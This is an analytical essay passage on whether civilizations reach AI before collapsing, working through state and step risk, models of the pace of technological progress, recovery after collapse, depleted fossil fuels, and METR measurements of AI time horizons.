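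If defences improve faster than the threat, g is negative and the annual risk falls. A risk that starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent a year never adds up to more than H = 0.5, so 61 percent of civilizations would survive it permanently and have as long as they needed to build AI.

Nuclear weapons provide some evidence that a danger can shrink while technology advances. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Alfano 2026) lists eight nuclear close calls between 1945 and 2020. Seven happened in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991, and only one in the 29 years after. At the Cold War rate, we would expect about five in the later period, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 4 percent. The true drop may be smaller, since governments may still be hiding recent incidents and the earlier ones came in clusters. In Alfano's model, the yearly risk of nuclear war after the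 Cold War is between a third and a tenth of its earlier level, but most of that reduction comes from a built-in assumption. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with a risk that rises every year.

### Whether the danger arrives before AI

Even if destructive power grows without limit, it stops a civilization from reaching AI only if it grows soon enough. Sotos argues that biotechnology should come early everywhere, because any species that evolved will have hereditary diseases and want to cure them. But he compares its arrival with interstellar colonization, which is far more difficult, and doesn't argue that it comes before AI. He also says that machine intelligences could count towards E if they had the means to end civilization. If those machines match their makers at most intellectual work, the civilization has already reached AI. Narrower systems could raise E before then by giving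 untrained people some of the abilities of experts.

A civilization can also be short-lived by astronomical standards and still have plenty of time to build AI. In one of Sotos's examples, a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization. At that rate, 78 percent of civilizations would survive the first 250 years, but only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years.

Cai and colleagues' simulation of the Galaxy shows the same thing on a larger scale. In it, intelligent life has a fixed chance of destroying itself in each million-year step, which they vary without trying to estimate. In one version, raising this chance from zero to 99 percent cuts the peak number of intelligent species from about 5.4 million to 40. But a 99 percent risk spread evenly over a million years is less than 0.0005 percent a year, so 99.9 percent of civilizations would survive 250 years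 of it.

If AI and destructive power both advance with general technical progress, a civilization that develops twice as fast passes through the same levels of danger in half the time. This halves the cumulative hazard H if the risk builds up with time rather than with each advance. In the example that starts at 0.01 percent, the share reaching AI would rise from 48 percent to 69 percent if development took 125 years instead of 250.

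A defender of this view therefore needs to show that dangerous technology spreads well before AI arrives. With 180,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, Sotos's median lifetime is 38 years, so most civilizations fail before reaching AI only if these people acquire their power more than 38 years before it arrives. If the gap is 10 years, 84 percent of civilizations reach AI, and if it is 100 years, only 17 percent do.

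## The case that risk comes with each advance, not each year

Some dangers come from taking a particular step, no matter when a civilization takes it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could have, the test would have been just as deadly in 1955 or 2045. In both arguments so far, danger builds up with time, so a civilization that develops quickly faces less of it. But a short interval between industrialization and AI gives no protection against dangers that come from the steps themselves.

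### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and builds up with the time spent in it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, uses the example of an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a particular advance and doesn't generally depend on how long the advance takes.

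Nuclear weapons have posed both kinds of risk: a step risk at the first test, and a state risk that adds danger each year thousands of warheads are kept ready to launch. The EA Forum entry infers that transitions pose most of the risk to humanity's survival, because natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be step risks. Nuclear arsenals are a big exception to this pattern, as are the thousands of people in Sotos's model who could each end civilization in any given year.

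The total step risk depends on the number of dangerous steps. If a civilization must take n steps before it can build AI, and each has a probability p of causing collapse, its chance of getting through is (1 − p)^n. With five steps at 10 percent each, that chance is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, whether the steps take 100 years or 1,000.

At a 10 percent risk per step, more than half of civilizations survive six steps, but fewer than half survive seven. The break-even risk, at which exactly half survive, is 12.9 percent per step for five steps and 3.4 percent for twenty. The risk per step could therefore be low enough for most civilizations to reach AI, but the short interval gives no reason to think it is.

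A step risk is easy to mistake for a state risk in the historical record. A civilization that takes five such steps in 100 years has an average hazard rate of 0.53 percent a year, while one that takes them in 1,000 years has a rate of 0.053 percent. Anyone who applied the fast civilization's rate to the slow one would predict that 0.5 percent of slow civilizations survive, when 59 percent would. A yearly estimate from human history could mislead us the same way about species that develop more slowly.

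Most civilizations presumably face both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how fast to develop AI, counts state hazard for every month at a given level of capability and step hazard for every unit of capability gained. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. The same accounting for the whole interval gives

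H = (yearly state risk × years exposed) + (total step risk).

Most civilizations survive if H is below 0.69. Five steps that each carry a 10 percent risk contribute 0.53. The remainder allows a state risk of 0.17 percent a year over 100 years of exposure, but only 0.017 percent a year over 1,000. A short interval therefore still helps, but it reduces only the state risk's contribution to H.

AI may be the most dangerous step, and the EA Forum entry describes it as perhaps the clearest step risk. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks the state risk we face before AI is low compared with the step risk from AI. But a civilization whose AI destroys it has still reached AI, so Bostrom could be right even if most civilizations reach AI and few survive it.

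### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. No ball can be put back, since "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

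Nuclear weapons show that the danger of an advance depends partly on luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a nuclear explosion could be set off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other scientists would have found the same method. Governments might have had to confiscate glass and batteries, probably after several cities had been destroyed.

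If one invention in a thousand were a black ball and black balls came up at random, half of all civilizations would draw one within 693 inventions, no matter how quickly they invented things. But the order isn't random, because many inventions depend on earlier ones. A black ball prevents a civilization from reaching AI only if it comes up before AI.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization has far stronger policing and global governance than ours. He considers it an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, most civilizations could still reach AI, because the dangerous level of technology might lie beyond AI or the devastation might not stop them from getting there. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's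 population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Industry and science could recover from either, or even continue through it.

Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, the vulnerable period would have begun with the discovery and ended when some protective technology became affordable, if it ever did. A discovery can therefore begin a dangerous period, and whether faster progress helps depends on what ends that period.

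Suppose each of five inventions exposes a civilization to a risk of 0.35 percent a year until it has a defence. If a defence takes 30 years to organize however fast technology moves, each invention carries a total risk of about 10 percent, and 59 percent of civilizations get through all five. For this argument, that is a step risk, even though the danger is spread over decades. If a defence instead depends on later technology, a civilization that develops twice as fast has one after 15 years, and 77 percent get through. But speed could also increase the risk if the worst dangers come from combinations of technologies that nobody can yet defend against, because a fast civilization has more undefended technologies at once.

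### Adding up risk by technology instead of by year

The economist Charles Jones proposed a "Russian roulette" model of progress in 2016. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, every proportional increase in technology carries the same risk, however quickly it comes. If each doubling has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a 32-fold improvement takes five doublings, and 59 percent of civilizations survive it.

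People in Jones's roulette model can also choose to stop developing new technology. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as they grow richer, further progress is eventually not worth the risk. Stopping protects them from later catastrophes, but if they stop before AI, they never reach it. A civilization in this model can therefore fail to reach AI either through catastrophe or by stopping while it is prosperous.

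Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare fast and slow progress by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of years. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v the pace, meaning the amount by which A rises each year. A civilization crosses a small stretch of technology dA in a time dA/v. The cumulative hazard is therefore

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA,

where the second integral runs over every level of technology between industrialization and AI. Because v is in the denominator, a civilization that moves through a dangerous stretch faster accumulates less risk there.

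Suppose a civilization spends 100 years at a level where the risk is 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.5 percent and 20 years at 1 percent. These periods contribute 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2 to H, for a total of 0.55, so 58 percent of such civilizations survive. If they develop twice as fast, every period is half as long, H is 0.275, and 76 percent survive. They reach the 1 percent level after 75 years instead of 150, so people living at the time might well think faster progress was making them less safe, even though it raises the chance of surviving all three periods.

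This holds if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let it depend on the pace as well. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is proportional to the pace raised to a power k, so h = cv^k, where c is a constant. If AI is L units of technology away, a civilization takes L/v years to reach it, and

H = cv^k × L/v = cLv^(k−1).

The exponent falls by one because a faster civilization spends fewer years getting there. When k = 0, the yearly risk is the same at any pace, so it is a state risk. When k = 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same, as in Jones's model. When k = 2, doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous.

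The table shows the share of civilizations that reach AI at each value of k. In every row, a civilization that takes 250 years to reach AI faces the same cumulative hazard as one that goes through five steps with a 10 percent risk each.

| Value of k | Yearly risk if the pace doubles | AI after 500 years | AI after 250 years | AI after 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 35% | 59% | 77% |
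| 1 | Doubles | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | Quadruples | 77% | 59% | 35% |

The argument from a short interval works only if k is below 1. If k is above 1, a short interval is a reason to expect fewer civilizations to reach AI.

Nobody has measured k, but there are reasons to think haste adds danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning about a technology by using it from learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time. If a society can't reverse what it has deployed, going slowly lets it stop before deploying more if it discovers harm. It also allows time for laws and technical safeguards. At Los Alamos, a later test would have given the physicists longer to check their calculation, though it would not have changed the result.

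On the other hand, some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs no more when two risky experiments happen in the same year. By contrast, every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In their model, once a society is giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even if k is somewhat above 1. They warn that the model overstates how much safety measures can be shared.

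The best pace may therefore lie between the slowest and the fastest. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize that acceleration usually lowers risk or leaves it unchanged. In the December 2025 version, they look for the growth rate that minimizes risk and find that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if the danger of experiments grows more than proportionally with their pace. The rate is never zero if there is any state risk.

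Suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and step risk with k = 2 adds 0.1 percent a year at the pace that leads to AI in 250 years. Then H is 0.5, and 61 percent of civilizations reach AI. If they take only 125 years, the step risk rises to 0.4 percent a year, and 54 percent reach AI. If they take 500 years, the step risk falls to 0.025 percent a year, but they face the state risk for twice as long, and the share is again 54 percent. The safest interval is 250 years, and even halving or doubling it lowers the share that reach AI by only seven percentage points.

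### Whether richer civilizations buy safety

The pace of progress might also affect how much a civilization is willing to spend on safety. Economists call it a "Kuznets curve" when something rises and then falls as a society gets richer, as pollution sometimes does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk of permanent catastrophe could follow the same curve.

In their model, a society chooses how much of its potential consumption to give up for safety. A poor society gives up nothing, because extra consumption is very valuable to it and the future it would protect is worth less. The hazard rate therefore rises with technology. A rich society gains little from more consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up more and more, and eventually the hazard rate falls. Faster growth then has a second advantage, because it brings the safer period sooner.

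The hazard falls fast enough to give a society some chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people get richer. Safety measures must also be effective enough that the hazard rate would fall if a society kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume they are, and acknowledge that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero. In the 2020 draft that introduced the idea, Aschenbrenner also warned that preventing an eventual catastrophe might be impossible under some conditions.

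The model also assumes that governments respond optimally, which is hard to believe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, about a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates safety spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts that also serve other purposes. They also note that three centuries ago there were apparently no efforts to reduce existential risk, which is at least consistent with richer societies spending more on safety.

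But danger may itself discourage spending on safety. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, because it is less likely to survive to benefit from long-term investments. Its incentive to prevent extinction therefore weakens as the danger grows. This could delay or prevent the fall in risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more basic objection in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Many writers believe that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad argues that this is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporters of the view have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a possible defence.

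According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the 2020 version of the curve the best argument for a time of perils. He objects that it treats consumption as the source of the risk, when the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology. But it still assumes that spending on safety can outpace the new dangers, which is much of what a sceptic would want shown. It therefore provides little evidence that our time of perils will end, though it explains how one could.

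### Surviving until AI instead of forever

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a civilization survives its own technology forever. That requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero, because any constant risk, however small, eventually destroys every civilization. This report asks only whether civilizations survive until they reach AI, and most could survive that long even if the risk stayed constant.

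Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the argument about AI less. Thorstad uses a risk of 20 percent per century to represent a pessimistic view. If the time of perils never ended and the risk stayed at that level, only 11 percent of civilizations would last 1,000 years, but 57 percent would last 250, so most could still reach AI.

For the same reason, the falling half of the Kuznets curve may come too late to help. In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the danger began in 1949 and set today's risk at about 0.1 percent a year. The risk grows by 2 percent a year until about 2049, and in the long run it falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A civilization that built AI around 2049 would not benefit from the decline.

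In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of surviving from today onwards, forever, is about 65 percent, while the chance of getting through the century from 1949 to 2049 is 93 percent. Speed matters little at these levels of risk, as jumping ahead by ten years today would raise the chance of surviving forever by only 0.7 percentage points. These figures don't show that most civilizations reach AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the settings for illustration, and their hazard rate leaves out collapses from which a civilization could recover.

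The case for caution also depends on which of the two questions is asked. Slowing progress can help a civilization reach AI, though halting it can't. In the k = 2 row of the table, a civilization that takes 2,500 years instead of 250 raises its chance of reaching AI from 59 to 95 percent. But a state risk of just 0.03 percent a year would more than cancel this advantage, leaving the slow civilization with a 45 percent chance and the fast one with 55.

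## The case that a collapse only delays AI

If survivors can rebuild industry, a civilization may collapse several times and still reach AI. The calculations in the earlier arguments exclude this possibility because they treat the first collapse as final. If rebuilding is possible, a civilization's chance of reaching AI depends on how many attempts it gets and how likely each one is to end in collapse. An attempt runs from industrialization to either AI or collapse.

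### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt reaches AI. Let r be the recovery probability, the chance that a collapsed civilization industrializes again and gets another attempt. A collapse that kills everyone allows no recovery, so r already accounts for the risk of extinction.

A civilization succeeds at its first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)r it fails but recovers, and if nothing else has changed, its chance of eventual success is then the same as it was at the start. Calling that chance P,

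P = p + (1 − p)rP,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)r).

Suppose the yearly risk of collapse is 0.5 percent for 250 years, which makes p about 30 percent. If r is 0.9, 81 percent of civilizations eventually reach AI, and if r is 0.5, 46 percent do. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, p is only 8 percent, and slightly fewer than half eventually reach AI even if r is 0.9.

| Chance per attempt | No recovery | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
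|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 8% | 8% | 15% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% | 90% |

The odds of eventual success are the odds for a single attempt divided by 1 − r, where r is the probability of recovery. A recovery probability of 0.5 therefore doubles the odds, and one of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles them again, so when r is high, small disagreements about it change the odds a lot.

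Recovery also raises the break-even rate, the yearly risk of collapse at which half of civilizations reach AI. With r at 0.9, more than half reach AI as long as p is above 9.1 percent. The break-even rate then rises from 0.28 to 0.96 percent a year for 250 years of exposure, and from 0.87 to 3 percent for 80 years.

So far, a civilization that rebuilds has counted as the same civilization. Counting each industrial period as a separate civilization gives a different answer. With p at 30 percent and r at 0.9, a species that industrializes goes through 2.7 industrial periods on average, and 81 percent of such species eventually build AI, but only 30 percent of the industrial periods produce it. The claim that most civilizations reach AI before they collapse would then be false.

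### Whether anyone would be left

Recovery needs survivors, and Rodriguez argues that humans would be very hard to wipe out. She considers extinction within a generation very unlikely even if a nuclear winter and its aftermath killed 90 percent of people, and fairly unlikely if a worse catastrophe killed 99.99 percent, leaving 800,000. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

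One reason is that stored food and other supplies would last the remaining population between a year and a decade, giving people time to learn to farm and fish. Another is that survivors would live in scattered groups. If eight million people remained in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 died out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

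That calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the danger if this is wrong. A long winter or a persistent disease could strike most groups at once. Her argument also relies on humans living on every continent and including one or two billion subsistence farmers. An intelligent species that lived in only one region, or depended on a single food, could be much easier to wipe out.

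### Whether industry would return

Survivors could last for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, argues that industry is more fragile than agriculture. Many societies took up farming independently, but industrialization began only once, although China and Bengal seem to have had most of the conditions often thought necessary for it. This suggests that industrialization took some luck, in which case a collapsed civilization could take a long time to industrialize again.

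The single origin of industry has another explanation. Farming began when distant peoples had little contact, so several had time to discover it independently. As the history essay *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) points out, the world of the 1700s was far more interconnected, and industry spread from one place before it could arise separately in others. The single case is therefore weak evidence that industry is rare, but it also gives little reason to think industry is common. Rodriguez writes that Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the twelfth century, and historians still disagree about whether it came close to an industrial revolution.

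Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate of how long recovery would take, in a draft from 2019 and 2020 that she later posted with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She starts with the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories, and then guesses how much faster or slower each difference in circumstances would make a second industrialization:

| Difference from the first time | Change in speed |
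|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original, so it takes 100 to 3,700 years. In her pessimistic version, the first industrialization was a lucky accident and recovery takes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

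Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the other factors together multiply the speed of recovery by between 0.5 and 9, and recovery takes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The case that surviving knowledge would speed recovery is more concrete. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal before they relearned how to smelt ore, and copy a precision screw instead of spending two or three centuries perfecting one. Surviving examples aren't always enough, though. Rodriguez notes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

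Rodriguez converts these times into chances of recovery by comparing them with the natural rate of human extinction. If that rate is one in 870,000 a year, a limit based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, the chance of recovery is between 97 and 99.99 percent. If it is one in 14,000 a year, a much more cautious limit based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the chance falls to between 32 and 93 percent in the pessimistic version.

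At the lower extinction rate, humans would have so much time that the speed of recovery hardly matters. Even a wait of 18,000 years leaves a 98 percent chance of recovery. But the calculation assumes that industry eventually returns if people survive long enough. If there is a 20 percent chance that something permanently prevents its return, r cannot be higher than 0.8, however long people survive.

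Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She hasn't published revised probabilities.

### Spent coal and poorer resources

A civilization that collapses late in its industrial period will have used up much of its most accessible fuel. Coal supplied 10 percent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 64 percent in 1760 and 93 percent in 1860, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Energy Transitions in History*. British iron production grew from about 28,000 tonnes a year in the 1750s to 2.5 million in 1850. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* says this growth would have been impossible without coal.

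Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology, considered alternatives to fossil fuels in a 2015 essay. In an extract in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagines a society that attaches generators to windmills and waterwheels, then progresses to hydroelectric dams and electric trains. But in a passage reprinted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he questions whether anyone without cheap coal could afford to experiment with wasteful early steam engines, and whether a society could learn to build internal combustion engines without first practising on much simpler steam engines. He concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

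Salvaged solar panels would help only for a while. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* reports that, according to Dartnell, their output falls by about 1 percent a year, so they would lose half of it in about 70 years. Making new panels requires processes similar to those used to make computer chips. A society might therefore recover steel and railways long before it could make the electronics that AI needs.

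Rodriguez is more optimistic about fuel. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could dig there without advanced equipment. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and forests can regrow to supply more of it. But *Irrecoverable collapse*, an EA Forum post that calls accessible fossil fuels a one-time endowment, leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal.

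A commenter on Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines?* roughly guessed that industry has a 5 percent chance of never returning after a collapse. On this estimate, doubling the remaining fossil fuels would remove only about a twentieth of that risk. If that is right, r is about 0.95 for collapses that leave survivors, and coal is a small part of the risk. But this is only one person's guess, and the same person expects only 5 percent of mineable coal to stay in the ground on present trends.

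The fuel problem may also not apply to every civilization. A species that industrialized without fossil fuels would not need them to industrialize again, and one that collapsed early in its industrial period would have plenty left. The problem is worst for a civilization like ours, which relied on coal and has been burning it for centuries.

Later recoveries may be hard even if the first is easy. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, by the EA Forum user Arepo, compares resources to apples on a tree. Each civilization picks the lowest ones, so the next needs a taller ladder. A reader objected that once a society has rebuilt the ladders, it no longer has a problem. Arepo replied that the later stages of development could be harder too.

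The formula for P assumes unlimited attempts, each with the same r. The next table keeps r at 0.9 but limits how many times a civilization can recover.

| Recoveries possible | AI reached if p = 8% | AI reached if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 30% |
| One | 15% | 49% |
| Two | 20% | 61% |
| Three | 25% | 68% |
| No limit | 47% | 81% |

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of reaching AI, two recoveries are enough for most civilizations to get there. If each has an 8 percent chance, a civilization needs many attempts, so a limit of three cuts its chance of eventual success almost in half. Depletion therefore weakens the argument from recovery most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, which is also when the argument is most needed.

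### Models that follow a civilization through its collapses

Arepo built two calculators that combine these considerations, and explains them in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*. The simpler one moves civilization between states:

- **Preindustrial:** technology has fallen below the level of the first industrial revolution.
- **Industrial:** there are factories, but nothing yet that could bring civilization down.
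- **Time of perils:** civilization can destroy itself and has no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. Arepo dates ours from 1945.
- **Multiplanetary:** at least two settlements could each carry on without the other.
- **Interstellar or extinct:** the two final states, which civilization never leaves.

The user chooses the probability of each move, such as the chance that a time of perils ends in a fall to preindustrial technology. The calculator then calculates the chance of eventually becoming interstellar, however many collapses happen on the way. This uses the same reasoning as the formula for P, but with more states that a civilization can fall back to. A fuller version lets the probabilities change after each collapse and treats every year of progress through a time of perils as a separate state, so it can also include smaller setbacks, such as the loss of ten years of progress.

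With one early set of Arepo's inputs, the chance of becoming interstellar is 52 percent from our present state, 28 percent from a later time of perils and 23 percent from a preindustrial state. A preindustrial society has to pass through another time of perils to become interstellar, so its chance of reaching one is 23 divided by 28, or about 82 percent. With these inputs, rebuilding is fairly likely, but a later time of perils is much less promising than ours.

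In the fuller calculator, falling to a preindustrial state lowers the chance of becoming interstellar from 38 to 22 percent in Arepo's pessimistic scenario and from 70 to 59 percent in the optimistic one. With inputs from David Denkenberger, who co-founded the disaster-food organization ALLFED, the chance falls from 62 to 45 percent.

Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses. The calculators also estimate the chance of interstellar settlement rather than of reaching AI, and neither models AI separately. They would count a civilization that built AI and was then destroyed by it as a failure, even though it reached AI, so the chance of reaching AI could be considerably higher than these figures.

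The thousand-year simulations by Blanco and colleagues model resources in more detail, for ten imagined futures of Earth. In each future, civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year it is active. When the stock runs out, civilization collapses even without a random disaster. After a dormant period, it restarts with some fraction of the original resources.

In the future called Living with the Land, for example, civilization begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, then restarts with 10 percent of the original stock, or 60 units, which lasts 24 years. From then on it is active for 24 years in every 124. Over the millennium it is active 38 percent of the time, the lowest share of the ten futures, although its risk of random disaster is zero.

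In a future called Ouroboros, by contrast, 35 percent of the resources return. Its first active period lasts about 615 years and its next about 215, and it is active 87 percent of the time. Two other futures never collapse, because Blanco and colleagues set their resource use and risk of disaster to zero. Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run.

In these seven, the researchers changed one setting at a time. The fraction of resources that returns after a collapse and the rate at which civilization uses them generally had the largest effects. In Living with the Land, for example, these two settings matter because the length of each later active period is the returning stock divided by yearly use. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a high-technology future where the yearly risk of disaster mattered most.

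These are assumptions about Earth's future. Blanco and colleagues say their settings for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Their equations make every collapse lead to a recovery, which sets r to 1, so the simulations can't help estimate it. The simulations also leave out the emergence of machine intelligence.

The simulations show a weakness in counting every restart as an attempt at AI. Living with the Land collapses between six and seven times on average, but a restart that lasts 24 years is hardly a full attempt unless most technology survives the collapse. How much survives had almost no effect on the simulated results, because technology in the model doesn't affect resources or disasters. But it could decide whether a society reaches AI, since one that kept most of its technology might need only a few more decades.

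### Whether the next attempt would be safer

The formula for P also assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. A second attempt could be faster, because people would have books and would know that computers are possible, but those books would also describe weapons, so the danger could begin earlier. If a first attempt includes 80 dangerous years, each with a 0.5 percent risk of collapse, it has a 67 percent chance of reaching AI. If the second attempt takes 125 years instead of 250 but is dangerous from the beginning, the chance falls to 54 percent. This is an extreme case, since a society with steam engines could not enrich uranium even with instructions.

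Poorer resources could slow the dangerous part as well as the safe part. If costly energy and scarce metals doubled the exposure window from 80 years to 160, the chance of reaching AI before another collapse would be 45 percent. But people who remembered a collapse might be more careful, and halving the yearly risk over 80 years would raise the chance to 82 percent. Nobody has seen an industrial civilization make a second attempt, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger.

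Second attempts will probably go worse on average, even if civilizations don't change, because those that collapse are disproportionately the quarrelsome or careless ones, and they may well be the same the next time. Suppose half of all civilizations have a 50 percent chance of reaching AI at every attempt and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average chance is 30 percent at the first attempt, but 24 percent among those that fail and try again. With r at 0.9, 72 percent eventually reach AI, compared with 81 percent if every civilization had the same 30 percent chance.

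A long delay matters much less, since a civilization is more likely to run out of accessible resources than time. Even the slowest recovery in Rodriguez's estimates, 33,000 years, is very short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that Earth should remain habitable.

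## How long the interval is and how much its length matters

Earth's interval between industrialization and AI is the only one we can date, and it has lasted about 250 years so far. Disagreement about when AI will arrive changes this total very little. But other civilizations could take several times as long, and a minority of slow ones can be enough to overturn the claim that most reach AI before they collapse.

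### Dating Earth's interval

Steam power is the natural starting point. James Watt devised a much more efficient steam engine in 1765, his first commercial engines went into use in 1776, and by the mid-1780s they were driving factory machinery. Depending on the date chosen, industrialization began 240 to 260 years ago.

Shostak uses a later starting point, the development of radio in the 1890s. The exposure window plausibly opened later still, with nuclear weapons in 1945. The table gives the number of years from each starting point to four possible dates for AI.

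| Starting point | AI in 2026 | AI in 2030 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial steam engines, 1776 | 250 | 254 | 264 | 324 |
| Radio, 1895 | 131 | 135 | 145 | 205 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 85 | 95 | 155 |

Starting from 1765 instead of 1776 adds 11 years to the first row, nearly as much as moving AI from 2026 to 2040.

### AI at the end of 2026

The interval has already ended if today's AI matches humans at most intellectual work. Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length,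 in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress was still rapid but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data, and the November update adds tasks that take people far longer. AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that in 2023 a model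 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

An AI with a time horizon of eight hours could not necessarily do a full day of a professional's work. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and that the people it times know as little about each project as a new employee would. AI does worse on messier tasks. Its results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

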